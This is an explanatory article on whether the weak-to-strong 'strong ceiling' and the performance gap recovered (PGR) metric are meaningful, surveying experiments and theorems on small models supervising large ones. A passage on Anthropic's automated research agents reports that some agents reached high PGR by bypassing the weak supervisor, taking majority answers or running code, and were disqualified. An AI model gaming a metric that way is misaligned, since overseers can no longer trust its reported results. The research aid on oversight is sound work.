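# Whether the weak-to-strong ceiling benchmark is meaningful outside language tasks

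## How the strong ceiling is set and what it is meant to show

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a capable machine learning model trained on the error-prone answers of a less capable one can become more accurate than the model that supplied them. Researchers study this effect mainly because of a problem in AI safety. Developers steer today's language models largely by human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training reinforces the kinds they prefer. RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Few raters could say whether a million lines of complicated code follow the user's instructions or are safe to run, and their labels would contain mistakes that nobody could correct.

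OpenAI's research announcement *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reduced this to a question researchers could test on existing models, which is whether small models can supervise large ones. In the accompanying paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model in place of the human raters and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They hoped to rely on elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has rather than teaching it something new. A large model has usually learned a good internal representation of a task during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, so flawed labels might be enough to point it at the right task. The danger is that the large model learns to reproduce its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes.

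In computer vision, "weak-to-strong" also names an unrelated method that pairs a lightly altered copy of an image with a heavily altered one. The method goes back to *FixMatch* (2020) and appears under the name "weak-to-strong" in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Consistency in Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2022).

### The three training runs

The experiment needs a dataset whose labels the experimenters treat as correct for scoring, called the ground truth. For language, Burns and colleagues took 22 public datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects, and turned each into a yes-or-no task. A multiple-choice question, for instance, became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer to be marked right or wrong. They balanced the two classes so that guessing scores 50%. All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been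 pretrained. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

The first run produces the weak supervisor. The team split each dataset in half, keeping items that share a question in the same half. They then finetuned a small pretrained model, which means training it further on a particular task, using the first half and its ground truth labels. The small model's accuracy on a separate test set is the weak score. The model then labelled the second half of the data, and these predictions, including the errors, are the weak labels. On the language tasks they are probabilities, so an item might be labelled "0.8 likely to be correct" when the ground truth label is "yes".

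In the second run, a large model, the strong student, trains on the weak labels without any ground truth. Even the choice of when to stop training depends on agreement with weak labels on held-out items. Ground truth is used only in the test, which gives the student score.

In the third run, the experimenters start again from the same large pretrained model and finetune it on ground truth labels. The finetuned model's test score is the strong ceiling. The student and the ceiling model start out identical and differ in the quality of the labels they receive.

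Burns and colleagues combined the three scores into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{ceiling score} - \text{weak score}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test items right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor and above 1 if the student beats the ceiling.

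The example also shows why the third run deserves as much scrutiny as the second. If a better training method raised the ceiling model from 80% to 90%, PGR would drop from 0.6 to 0.4, even though the student's answers had not changed.

### What the ceiling stands for

Burns and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the ceiling should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows". The conference version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), dropped that phrase and described the ceiling as the strong model "applying its full capabilities to the task". Both descriptions go beyond what the procedure measures, which is the score from one training method and one set of labels.

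Burns and colleagues' results give an idea of how much the method matters. On a subset of the language tasks, they compared full finetuning, which adjusts the whole model, with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen model's internal features. With ground truth, finetuning averaged 82% and the probe 72%. Finetuning the model on weak labels and then fitting a probe with ground truth gave 78%. The pretrained model was the same throughout, so an experimenter who used plain probes would have put "everything the strong model knows" ten points lower. The same choice arises with images, where they used probes.

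"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also describes an experiment in which the strong model got extra training in generating text from the task's own data. This helped the student, but it also helped models trained on ground truth. To keep the comparison fair, the ceiling model got the same extra training, which raised the ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The adjustment was good practice, but it also shows that the model could do better than the original ceiling.

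Training the strong model on ground truth can teach it new things as well as elicit what it already knows. If thousands of correct labels do give it new knowledge, part of the gap between the student and the ceiling is knowledge that no weak supervisor could have elicited. EleutherAI, an open-source research group that repeated the experiment with public models, tried several ways of improving the student and found none that worked consistently. The group suggested that plain training on weak labels may already elicit nearly everything the strong model "knows" about these tasks. If so, the remaining gap is mostly not a failure of elicitation, and a PGR below 1 understates how well the weak labels elicited the model's existing knowledge. The failed improvements are thin evidence for this, since better methods may exist. But the three runs alone are not enough to tell whether the gap comes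 from incomplete elicitation or from new knowledge, because both lead to the same PGR.

The ceiling also requires correct labels, which the real problem lacks. If people had such labels for a task beyond human ability, they could train on them and would not need weak supervision. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and allowed the use of ground truth for scientific purposes. They also reported checking students against it many times while developing their methods. Because this can tune a method to the benchmark, they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets. PGR can therefore rank training methods on tasks where the answers are known, but that ranking then has to hold on tasks where they are not. EleutherAI concluded that even if a superhuman model did generalise as hoped, somebody would have to verify it with a signal more reliable than ordinary human labels.

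### The language results and the confidence loss

Burns and colleagues began with naive finetuning, which trains the student on the weak labels without further help. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. On the language datasets, the median PGR was above 20% even for very weak supervisors paired with far larger students, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. Results on chess puzzles were more mixed.

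Results were much worse on reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train assistants. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and RLHF uses its predictions as the training target. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size. The authors concluded that naive RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

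Their best-known remedy is an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. Naive finetuning penalises the student for every departure from the weak label, including the cases where the label is wrong and the student right. The confidence loss adds a second term that rewards the student for standing by its own prediction:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

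Here $f(x)$ is the probability of "yes" that the student assigns to item $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the weak supervisor's label. The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction, rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for the mismatch between a predicted probability and a target. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's rounded prediction counts relative to the weak label.

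The formula is equivalent to training on a blend of the weak label and the student's own rounded prediction. If the weak label for an item is 0.4, leaning towards no, and the student predicts 0.7, which rounds to 1, then with $\alpha$ at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. The confidence loss therefore pushes the student's prediction up, whereas naive finetuning would have pulled it down towards 0.4. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ gradually over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so that the student learned something from the weak labels before its own predictions began to count.

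With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than naive finetuning, which one would expect because the method helps only if the student's confident predictions are better than its supervisor's.

Later results have been more modest. When EleutherAI trained an 8-billion-parameter student with a half-billion-parameter supervisor, the loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) set $\alpha$ at 0.2, because the added term is unstable in small batches, and found a slight improvement. In *Generalizing Trust* (2025), which applied the method to trustworthiness properties of language models, performance tended to fall as the maximum $\alpha$ rose from 0 to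 1. The 80% figure comes from a very large gap between supervisor and student, which few other groups have had the models to reproduce.

Two features of the loss limit which tasks it can be used on. The threshold $t$ moves so that exactly half of each batch lands above it, which assumes that half of the answers are "yes". Burns and colleagues considered this balancing practical only for tasks with few classes, and many image datasets have hundreds of classes. The loss also requires a fixed set of answers, so *Generalizing Trust* had to leave it out of its privacy experiment, where the model writes free text.

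### Three tests for the benchmark

The three runs have become a standard procedure, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) and many other papers follow step by step. PGR was still a headline measure in April 2026, when Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described a team of AI agents that searched for better weak-to-strong methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent a week tuning earlier methods.

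Such numbers mean what they appear to mean only if the ceiling represents what the strong model can do, a high PGR shows generalisation and not something else, and PGR values can be compared across kinds of data.

The 2026 work describes the ceiling in two ways. Anthropic's summary explains a PGR of 1 as "the best performance the strong model could possibly deliver". *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, defines it as matching the student trained on ground truth. The experiment measures only the second, and the difference matters when the test data differ from the training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models in one domain and tested them in another. Naive students finished 6.37 points below a ceiling model trained on correct labels from the test domain. A model trained on correct labels from the original domain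 would still have fallen 5.22 points short, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points of the gap. When training and test data came from the same domain, the best method scored slightly above the ceiling, by 0.11 points on average, which would be impossible if the ceiling were a true upper limit.

An entry can score a high PGR without using weak supervision, as some from Anthropic's agents did. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the supervisor. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but less blatant routes to a high PGR are harder to catch. Burns and colleagues worried about pretraining leakage, in which the strong model has already seen the task, or human answers to it, during pretraining.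 They ran a small image experiment partly to rule this out. The kind of mistakes in the weak labels also affects PGR, because the strong model can more easily avoid copying errors that follow no pattern.

Comparison across kinds of data is the least examined of the three. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Each PGR is a share of a different gap between supervisor score and ceiling, so the two values don't show that the method works half as well on code as on mathematics. Studies also measure performance differently. Burns and colleagues used accuracy, whereas EleutherAI used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, and the two measures can yield different PGRs for the same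 three models. EleutherAI also had to discard four datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left almost no gap to divide by. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that students gained more on tasks where their predictions resembled the supervisor's less, and that the degree of resemblance depended mostly on the task. Changing the data can therefore change the PGR even if the training method stays the same.

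## What the mathematics says about the ceiling and the recovered gap

PGR is the fraction of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovers, so it depends on the size of that gap as well as on the student's gain. Suppose a supervisor scores 88% on some task and the ceiling is 90%. A student that scores 89% has recovered 50% of the gap. If the supervisor scores 40% on a harder task and the ceiling is again 90%, the same one-point gain recovers only 2% of the gap.

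### Noise and small gaps

A test set is a sample, and another sample of questions would give slightly different scores. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ test items, the typical size of this chance variation is the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 80% accuracy and 1,600 items it comes to one point. PGR divides by the gap, which magnifies the noise. If the three scores have independent errors of size $\sigma$ and the gap is $G$, then approximately

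$$\text{SE(PGR)} \approx \frac{\sigma}{G}\sqrt{1 + \text{PGR}^2 + (1-\text{PGR})^2}$$

The 1 under the square root comes from the student's score, the next term from the ceiling and the last from the supervisor. At a PGR of 0.5 the square root is about 1.22, so an error of one point in each score becomes an error in PGR of 2.4 percentage points when the gap is 50 points, 12 when it is 10 points and 61 when it is 2 points. An experimenter would need about 100 test items to bring the error in PGR down to 10 percentage points for the 50-point gap, 2,400 for the 10-point gap and 60,000 for the 2-point gap.

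Test-set noise is usually somewhat lower than the formula gives, because all three models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same hard ones, so the errors in their scores partly cancel. But the formula leaves out variation between training runs. It is also unreliable when the noise is as large as the gap, since the measured gap can then be close to zero or change sign.

Guo and Yang (2024) ran into this problem in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*. They trained open language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on one another's answers and tried discarding or down-weighting unreliable weak labels. In one pairing, Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The supervisor scored 11.6% and the ceiling was 12.6%. The student scored between 9.2% and 12.4%, depending on the training method, which gave PGRs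 between −2.43 and 0.85. With 1,319 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the 1-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

PGR was also about −2.4 on a set of ethical judgements with Llama2-7B as the supervisor. The student fell 18.5 points below its supervisor on that task, compared with 2.4 points on GSM8K. A reader who saw only the two PGRs would think the failures were equally bad.

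### When the supervisor beats the ceiling

The formula assumes that the strong model, given correct labels, does better than the supervisor. Guo and Yang found the opposite on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. Mistral-7B scored 89.4% as supervisor, and Llama3-8B scored 89.1% with correct labels. The gap was larger on the ethical judgements, where the supervisor scored 89.4% and the strong model 86.5%. They declared PGR invalid in both cases and left the entries blank.

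The formula would still have produced numbers, but they would have been misleading, because a negative gap gives a worse student a higher PGR. On HellaSwag the naive student scored 86.6%, 2.8 points below its supervisor. Dividing −2.8 by a gap of −0.3 gives a PGR of about +9.3. A student trained on filtered labels scored 90.0%, better than both the supervisor and the ceiling model, but its PGR would have been −2.

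Leaving such datasets out is the only sensible choice, but an average PGR then covers only the tasks where the nominally stronger model performed better. Experimenters who move to a new kind of data have to check again which model in each pair is stronger, because a model's size or general reputation does not determine which one is better at a given task.

### When the student passes the ceiling

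A PGR above 100% is arithmetically valid. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported 120.50% on GSM8K and 121.28% on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct as the supervisor and the pretrained Llama 3 70B as the student.

The training had two stages. In the first, the supervisor wrote ten worked solutions to each question, and the team used the most common final answer as the label. They dropped questions where too few of the ten solutions agreed and finetuned the student on the rest. This removed many wrong labels, but also many hard questions. In the second stage, the finetuned student answered the dropped questions. The team again kept only the answers on which the student's attempts agreed, added them to the first set, and finetuned the original 70B model on the combined data.

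The student had several advantages over the ceiling model, which had ordinary finetuning on the datasets' own answers. In the second stage, a strong model supplied the labels, so part of the training data was no longer weak supervision. The student's relabelling cannot fully explain the result, because the first stage alone reached 112.77% on MATH. The supervisor was also a chat model that Meta had already trained at length to write out solutions, and its worked solutions may be better training material than the datasets' own. When Burns and colleagues tested extra training for the student, they gave their ceiling model the same training. Shi and colleagues gave theirs no comparable treatment, such as training on several generated solutions per question whose final answers match the ground truth. Doing so would probably have raised the ceiling.

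The excess is also small in absolute terms. The published PGRs imply gaps of about 5.6 points on GSM8K and 9.4 points on MATH, so the student passed its ceilings by about 1.1 and 2.0 points. That is 15 questions out of 1,319 and 10 out of 500, roughly one standard error each. (The 18.2% that Shi and colleagues give as the naive student's MATH accuracy does not fit its PGR of 36.17%, which implies 27.2%.) But on GSM8K the student stayed above the ceiling at all four filtering thresholds that Shi and colleagues tried, which makes pure luck less likely, although the four results share one test set and one ceiling run.

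### The misfit theorem

The arithmetic of the ratio does not explain why a student should recover any of the gap. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a guarantee for regression, where models predict a number and error means the average squared difference. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed representation, a function that turns each input into a list of numbers. Finetuning then means fitting a simple function on top of that list. Their theorem is

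$$\text{err}(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le \text{err}(\text{supervisor}, \text{truth}) - \text{err}(\text{student}, \text{supervisor})$$

The last term is the misfit, the average squared disagreement between the student and its supervisor after training. The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least this amount.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The second, called realisability, is that the set contains the true function.

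The proof is geometric and treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. The functions the student can learn form a region, which contains the true function but usually not the supervisor. Training on weak labels puts the student at the point in the region nearest to the supervisor.

Because the region is convex, the straight line from the student to the truth stays inside it. The student is already at the region's nearest point to the supervisor, so a small step along this line cannot bring it closer to the supervisor. The angle at the student between the direction to the truth and the direction to the supervisor is therefore at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side, from supervisor to truth, is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides.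 Rearranging gives the theorem. If the student can learn every linear function of its representation, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. Under realisability, a strong model with enough correct labels reaches an error of zero, so PGR is at least (0.30 − 0.18)/0.30, or 40%. In general, the guaranteed PGR is the misfit divided by the supervisor's error. Another supervisor with the same error but a misfit of 0.24 would give the same student a PGR of at least 80%. The two cases have the same ceiling and supervisor accuracy, and differ only in how much of the supervisor's error the student cannot express.

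A student whose region contains the supervisor's function has a misfit of zero. With unlimited weak labels, it copies the supervisor exactly, so its PGR is zero.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Realisability is the assumption most likely to fail, because few representations allow a perfect answer. Charikar and colleagues proved a second version of the theorem for when the best function available to the student has an error of $\varepsilon$. This version adds a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and further terms for limited training data. The training-data terms shrink with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so making them ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as many labels.

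Because of the square root, even a small $\varepsilon$ can greatly weaken the guarantee. If the best achievable error in the example above is 0.01, the extra terms in the general proof already exceed the misfit of 0.12, so the guaranteed gain disappears. For a student that can learn all linear functions, an exact calculation gives a smaller reduction. The gain is then the misfit minus twice the overlap between the part of the supervisor's function that the student cannot represent and the part of the truth that it cannot represent. In the example the subtracted amount is at most 0.07, which leaves a guaranteed gain of 0.05 and a guaranteed PGR of about 17%, down from 40%. On one of the molecular datasets used to test the theorem, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, an impossible value for a squared error, while the student's actual error was 1.39.

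Convexity holds if finetuning only fits a linear function on a frozen representation, as a linear probe does. It generally fails when finetuning changes the whole network. Charikar and colleagues tested three non-convex cases by passing the linear function's output through a nonlinear step, and the gain still tracked the misfit closely. This is encouraging, but the experiments used small synthetic networks and don't cover full finetuning of a large model.

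The theorem also depends on which model has the better representation. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model with the better representation supervised the other, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same reversal happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The eight-layer student then learned a worse representation than its two-layer supervisor and also performed worse. A large disagreement between student and supervisor is therefore a good sign only if the student's representation is known to be better.

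The theorem is also limited to squared error, whereas most weak-to-strong experiments are classification tasks. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that covers cross-entropy. The paper also weakens the convexity assumption by using a student that is a weighted average of $k$ strong models, which adds an error term to the bound that vanishes as $k$ grows.

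Most published PGRs, however, are based on accuracy rather than cross-entropy. A student that raises its probability for a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers its cross-entropy, but its accuracy stays the same. A guaranteed improvement in cross-entropy therefore does not guarantee an accuracy-based PGR above zero.

### Which errors the student inherits

The misfit theorem takes the supervisor's error as given. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, asked where that error comes from and which part of it reaches the student. In their model, the supervisor trains on $n$ ground truth labels with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The supervisor's own variance is how much it would change if it were trained on a different sample of labels. The student then trains on $N$ weak labels.

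Finetuning usually relies on a small number of independent directions in a model's representation, and Dong and colleagues call that number the intrinsic dimension. Let it be $d_w$ for the supervisor and $d_s$ for the student, and let $c$ measure how far the two sets of directions overlap. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, each direction adds $v = \sigma^2/(n-d_w-1)$ to the supervisor's variance, and the two variances are

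$$\text{Var}(\text{supervisor}) = v\,d_w$$

$$\text{Var}(\text{student}) = v\left(c + (d_w - c)\,\frac{d_s}{N}\right)$$

The student inherits all of the supervisor's error along the directions they share. It can represent those mistakes, and they recur in every batch of weak labels, so more labels do not help. Along the directions that only the supervisor uses, the mistakes act like random noise in the student's training. They are scaled by $d_s/N$ and disappear as the number of weak labels grows.

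Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the task of naming a car's make from a photograph. If the supervisor judges by the shape of the body and the student looks at the badge, the supervisor's mistakes have almost nothing to do with badges. They average out over many pictures of each badge, so the student learns the right make. If the student also judged by body shape, it would learn the mistakes.

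The formulas show how strongly PGR depends on this overlap. The table uses $d_w = 200$ and $d_s = 100$, the dimensions in Dong and colleagues' simulations, with 400 ground truth labels for the supervisor and 1,000 weak labels for the student. Errors are in units of $\sigma^2$ and exclude the small part from imperfect representations.

| | Overlap of 10 | Overlap of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 1.005 | 1.005 |
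| Student's error | 0.146 | 0.508 |
| Ceiling error | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| PGR | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Error of strong model trained on the 400 labels | 0.334 | 0.334 |
| Outperforming ratio | 2.3 | 0.66 |

The supervisor and the ceiling each perform equally well in both columns, but PGR falls from 0.92 to 0.53. An experimenter who saw only the scores might conclude that the second student generalised worse, when it just had more in common with its supervisor. The ceiling here was trained on all 1,400 ground truth labels, including the supervisor's 400. Burns and colleagues trained theirs on ground truth labels for only the half of the data that the supervisor had labelled, so the definition of the ceiling also varies between studies.

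The last row is a measure that Dong and colleagues added because PGR leaves out an obvious alternative. Anyone who has correct labels for training the supervisor could train the strong model on them directly. The outperforming ratio is the error of that directly trained model divided by the error of the student:

$$\text{OPR} = \frac{\text{error of strong model trained on the few correct labels}}{\text{error of weakly supervised student}}$$

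A ratio above 1 means that weak supervision produced a better model than direct training would have, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse. With an overlap of 90, the student closes more than half of the gap but still has about 50% more error than the directly trained model. In the simulations with high overlap, students also beat their supervisors but did worse than the directly trained model. The ratio is most useful to people who have a small labelled dataset, which may not be available in the original safety problem.

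Both measures can also worsen as the supervisor gets more ground truth labels, even though every model in the comparison becomes more accurate. PGR can therefore differ between two studies that use the same models and task but split the data differently.

The account holds if random noise in the labels causes most of the error. When Dong and colleagues lowered the noise to about the level of the error from imperfect representations, the student could fail to beat its supervisor. Systematic mistakes, which come from what the supervisor's representation lacks, do not average out in the same way. The student's systematic error is bounded by the supervisor's systematic error plus a term for the limits of the student's representation.

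Dong and colleagues also tested the idea on networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph of their face, and found that PGR and the outperforming ratio were closely related to the estimated dimensions. Their estimate of the overlap is weak, however. The models' representations had different lengths, so the team matched them through a random rotation. This destroys any correspondence between particular directions, so the expected overlap depends only on the sizes of the two subspaces and of the representations. The experiment supports a role for intrinsic dimension in image models, but it provides little evidence about whether the student and the supervisor relied on the same features.

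### Predicting the gain without labels

In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman study systematic mistakes. They split each model's representation into a principal part, which a sample of the data captures reliably, and a remainder. The more the student's principal part overlaps with the space the supervisor's principal part does not cover, the further the student ends up from its ceiling.

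The supervisor gets some aspects of the task wrong because it cannot represent them. If the student's representation includes such an aspect, the student can learn the supervisor's mistakes on it, whereas the ceiling model would have learned to handle it correctly. If the principal part of the student's representation does not include the aspect, the student does not reproduce those mistakes, even when it fits the weak labels exactly.

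Xue and colleagues measure the distance to the ceiling as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's, which they call PredGap. Under certain conditions, including light regularisation, the student's error is approximately the ceiling's error plus PredGap. Putting this into the formula for PGR, with squared errors in place of accuracies, gives

$$\text{PGR} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{PredGap}}{\text{supervisor's error} - \text{ceiling error}}$$

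If the ceiling error is 0.05, the PredGap is 0.06 and the supervisor's error is 0.25, the student's error is about 0.11 and PGR is 1 − 0.06/0.20, or 70%.

The overlap measure requires task inputs and both models' representations, but no labels. It correlated strongly with the student's results in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 large language models on eight datasets, which covered language tasks and molecules. An experimenter could use it to choose between supervisors for a task without known answers, which neither PGR nor the ceiling allows. It does not predict PGR itself, because calculating the gap in PGR's denominator still requires ground truth.

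This is compatible with Dong and colleagues' finding that differences between the two representations help, because the two analyses deal with different errors. In Dong and colleagues' setting, both models can do the task well, and the student benefits because it does not share the directions in which the supervisor's label noise lies. Xue and colleagues consider a supervisor that lacks something the task requires. The student's ability to represent that missing part raises the ceiling without giving the student correct information about it. A better strong model can therefore have a lower PGR under the same supervisor, even if its own error has not risen.

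### Proofs that a supervisor's labels can beat ground truth

Burns and colleagues described the ceiling as the strong model's full capability. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues proved in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (2024) that training on another model's labels can give a lower error than training on the same number of correct labels. Their proof concerns linear regression with more features than training examples. In that setting, infinitely many linear functions fit the training labels perfectly, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest coefficients.

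When the model learns from correct labels, this preference for small coefficients shrinks them, most of all for features that vary little across the data. Those low-variance features are also nearly impossible to learn from so few examples, so their contribution to the labels acts like noise. A well-chosen supervisor can correct for both effects. The best one gives high-variance features more than their true weight and the others less. A simpler one leaves out the low-variance features and is accurate on the rest. That supervisor is weak in the ordinary sense, since it uses fewer features than the student, but the student still learns better from its labels than from the correct ones.

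The result depends on several conditions:

- The student must have more features than training examples. With more examples than features, Ildiz and colleagues proved that no supervisor's labels can beat ground truth.
- The features must differ in how much they vary. If all of them vary equally, the best possible supervisor is the truth itself.
- The supervisor must be suited to the data. The best one depends on the true coefficients, so designing it would require knowing the answer. The simpler one needs accurate coefficients for the features it keeps, which in the proof means unlimited correct labels.

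The advantage also has a limit. If feature variances and their contributions to the answer fall off as power laws, the best supervisor's labels give a lower error than true labels at every sample size, but adding examples reduces the error at the same rate with both. In one setting, four times as many examples halve the error with either kind of label.

Ildiz and colleagues finetuned ResNet-50, an image network, on small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset, using three-layer networks of three sizes as supervisors. The students beat their supervisors but stayed below the ceiling. The researchers attribute this shortfall to supervisors that did not select features in the way the theorem requires. There is no particular reason to expect an ordinary small model's errors to fall where they would help the student.

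*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves a more extreme result for classification about the directly trained model that Dong and colleagues use as a baseline. In its setting, the features are Gaussian and the true label depends on a single hidden direction, which the strong model's representation emphasises more than the supervisor's does. As the datasets grow, the supervisor's accuracy falls towards 50%, no better than guessing, while the student's approaches 100%. In some of these cases, the accuracy of the strong model trained directly on the supervisor's few correct labels also falls towards 50%. The student succeeds because it has enough weak labels to recover the answer, even though each carries only a tiny amount of information. With too few weak labels, its accuracy falls towards 50% as well.

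This student can represent its supervisor perfectly and fits every weak label it trains on. Under the misfit theorem, with unlimited weak labels, it would copy its supervisor and gain nothing. It does better than its supervisor here because it has more features than weak labels, so it can match every training label and still give different, better answers on new inputs. How closely a student fits its training labels is therefore not enough to tell whether it has generalised.

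When labels are scarce relative to features, then, the ceiling is not an upper limit on the strong model even in theory.

### What carries over to other data

These proofs concern lists of numbers and the functions one can fit to them, so they apply to pictures and chess positions as well as sentences, provided that the representation meets the proofs' assumptions. Experimenters have to establish that it does for each pair of models, and they can check part of this.

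A linear probe on a frozen image network meets the convexity assumption automatically. The probe's ceiling run gives a rough idea of how far realisability fails, because with plenty of correct labels, most of the remaining error comes from the limits of the representation or from label noise. Language models are not a safe reference point for realisability, since Burns and colleagues' probes on language tasks were far from perfect even with ground truth.

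The number of examples matters too. A probe with 2,000 features and 50,000 labelled pictures falls in the range where, by Ildiz and colleagues' result, no supervisor's labels can produce a better student than correct labels do. If the student still passed the ceiling, the cause would have to be something outside their model, such as chance or the difference between squared error and accuracy. The variance account requires noisy ground truth, so it explains less on a dataset whose labels people have checked carefully.

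The theorems therefore allow for weak-to-strong gains on images, but they don't imply that PGR on images will be similar to PGR on text. PGR depends on the overlap between the models, the number of labels and the quality of the strong representation, all of which can differ between images and text.

The proofs also take the strong model's representation as given, so their bounds are the same whether or not its quality comes from pretraining leakage.

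## Whether the student generalises or copies: tests on language models

A positive PGR means that the student ended up more accurate than its supervisor, which could have happened in at least four ways:

- The weak labels elicited knowledge that the strong model already had.
- The supervisor's errors were partly random, so they averaged out over thousands of labels.
- The supervisor's errors followed a pattern, but the student failed to learn it.
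- The experimenters compared many methods or stopping points against ground truth and reported the best.

Researchers hope the explanation is elicitation, because it could carry over to people supervising a superhuman model. Averaging would remove only human mistakes that follow no pattern. A student that fails to learn the pattern in its supervisor's mistakes might learn it if it were more capable, and researchers can't select methods against ground truth on a task without known answers. The four explanations can apply at once, so the experiments mostly show how much each contributes.

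### Agreement with the supervisor

Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer on test items, and split the result by whether the supervisor was right. On a yes-or-no task, the two agreement rates fix the student's accuracy. If the supervisor is right on a fraction $A$ of the items, and the student agrees with a fraction $r$ of its right answers and a fraction $e$ of its wrong ones, then

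$$\text{student's accuracy} = A\,r + (1-A)(1-e)$$

$$\text{overall agreement} = A\,r + (1-A)\,e$$

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student keeps 95% of the supervisor's right answers and copies 70% of its wrong ones. The student is then right 75.5% of the time and agrees with the supervisor 87.5% of the time. If the student copied only half of the wrong answers, accuracy and agreement would both be 81.5%.

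With naive finetuning, overall agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right, so the excess means students had learned some of the mistakes. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly on items the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. By the formulas above, this happens only when the student rejects more than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

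Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels and the training rewarded imitation. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. They point to similar findings in distillation, where one network trains on the output probabilities of another and often fails to match them.

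But on a yes-or-no task, a student that rejects a wrong answer is automatically right, so the finding is just that larger students are more accurate on the items their supervisor gets wrong. This could be because they know the answers or because they cannot learn the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes, and agreement rates alone do not distinguish the two. With more than two possible answers, a student can reject a wrong label and still be wrong. On chess puzzles, larger students also agreed less with their supervisors, yet their PGR fell.

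Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, which made students worse at reproducing the supervisor's answers but did not make them more accurate in the end. They also tried dropout, stronger weight decay and low-rank finetuning, which all restrict how closely a model can fit its training data, and none brought a significant improvement. They did not tune these methods thoroughly, but the results suggest that making the labels harder to fit is not enough to improve the student's accuracy.

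### Stopping before the student copies

Copying also shows up during training. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy on ground truth often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every training example once. The fall came from learning the supervisor's typical errors rather than from memorising repeated examples.

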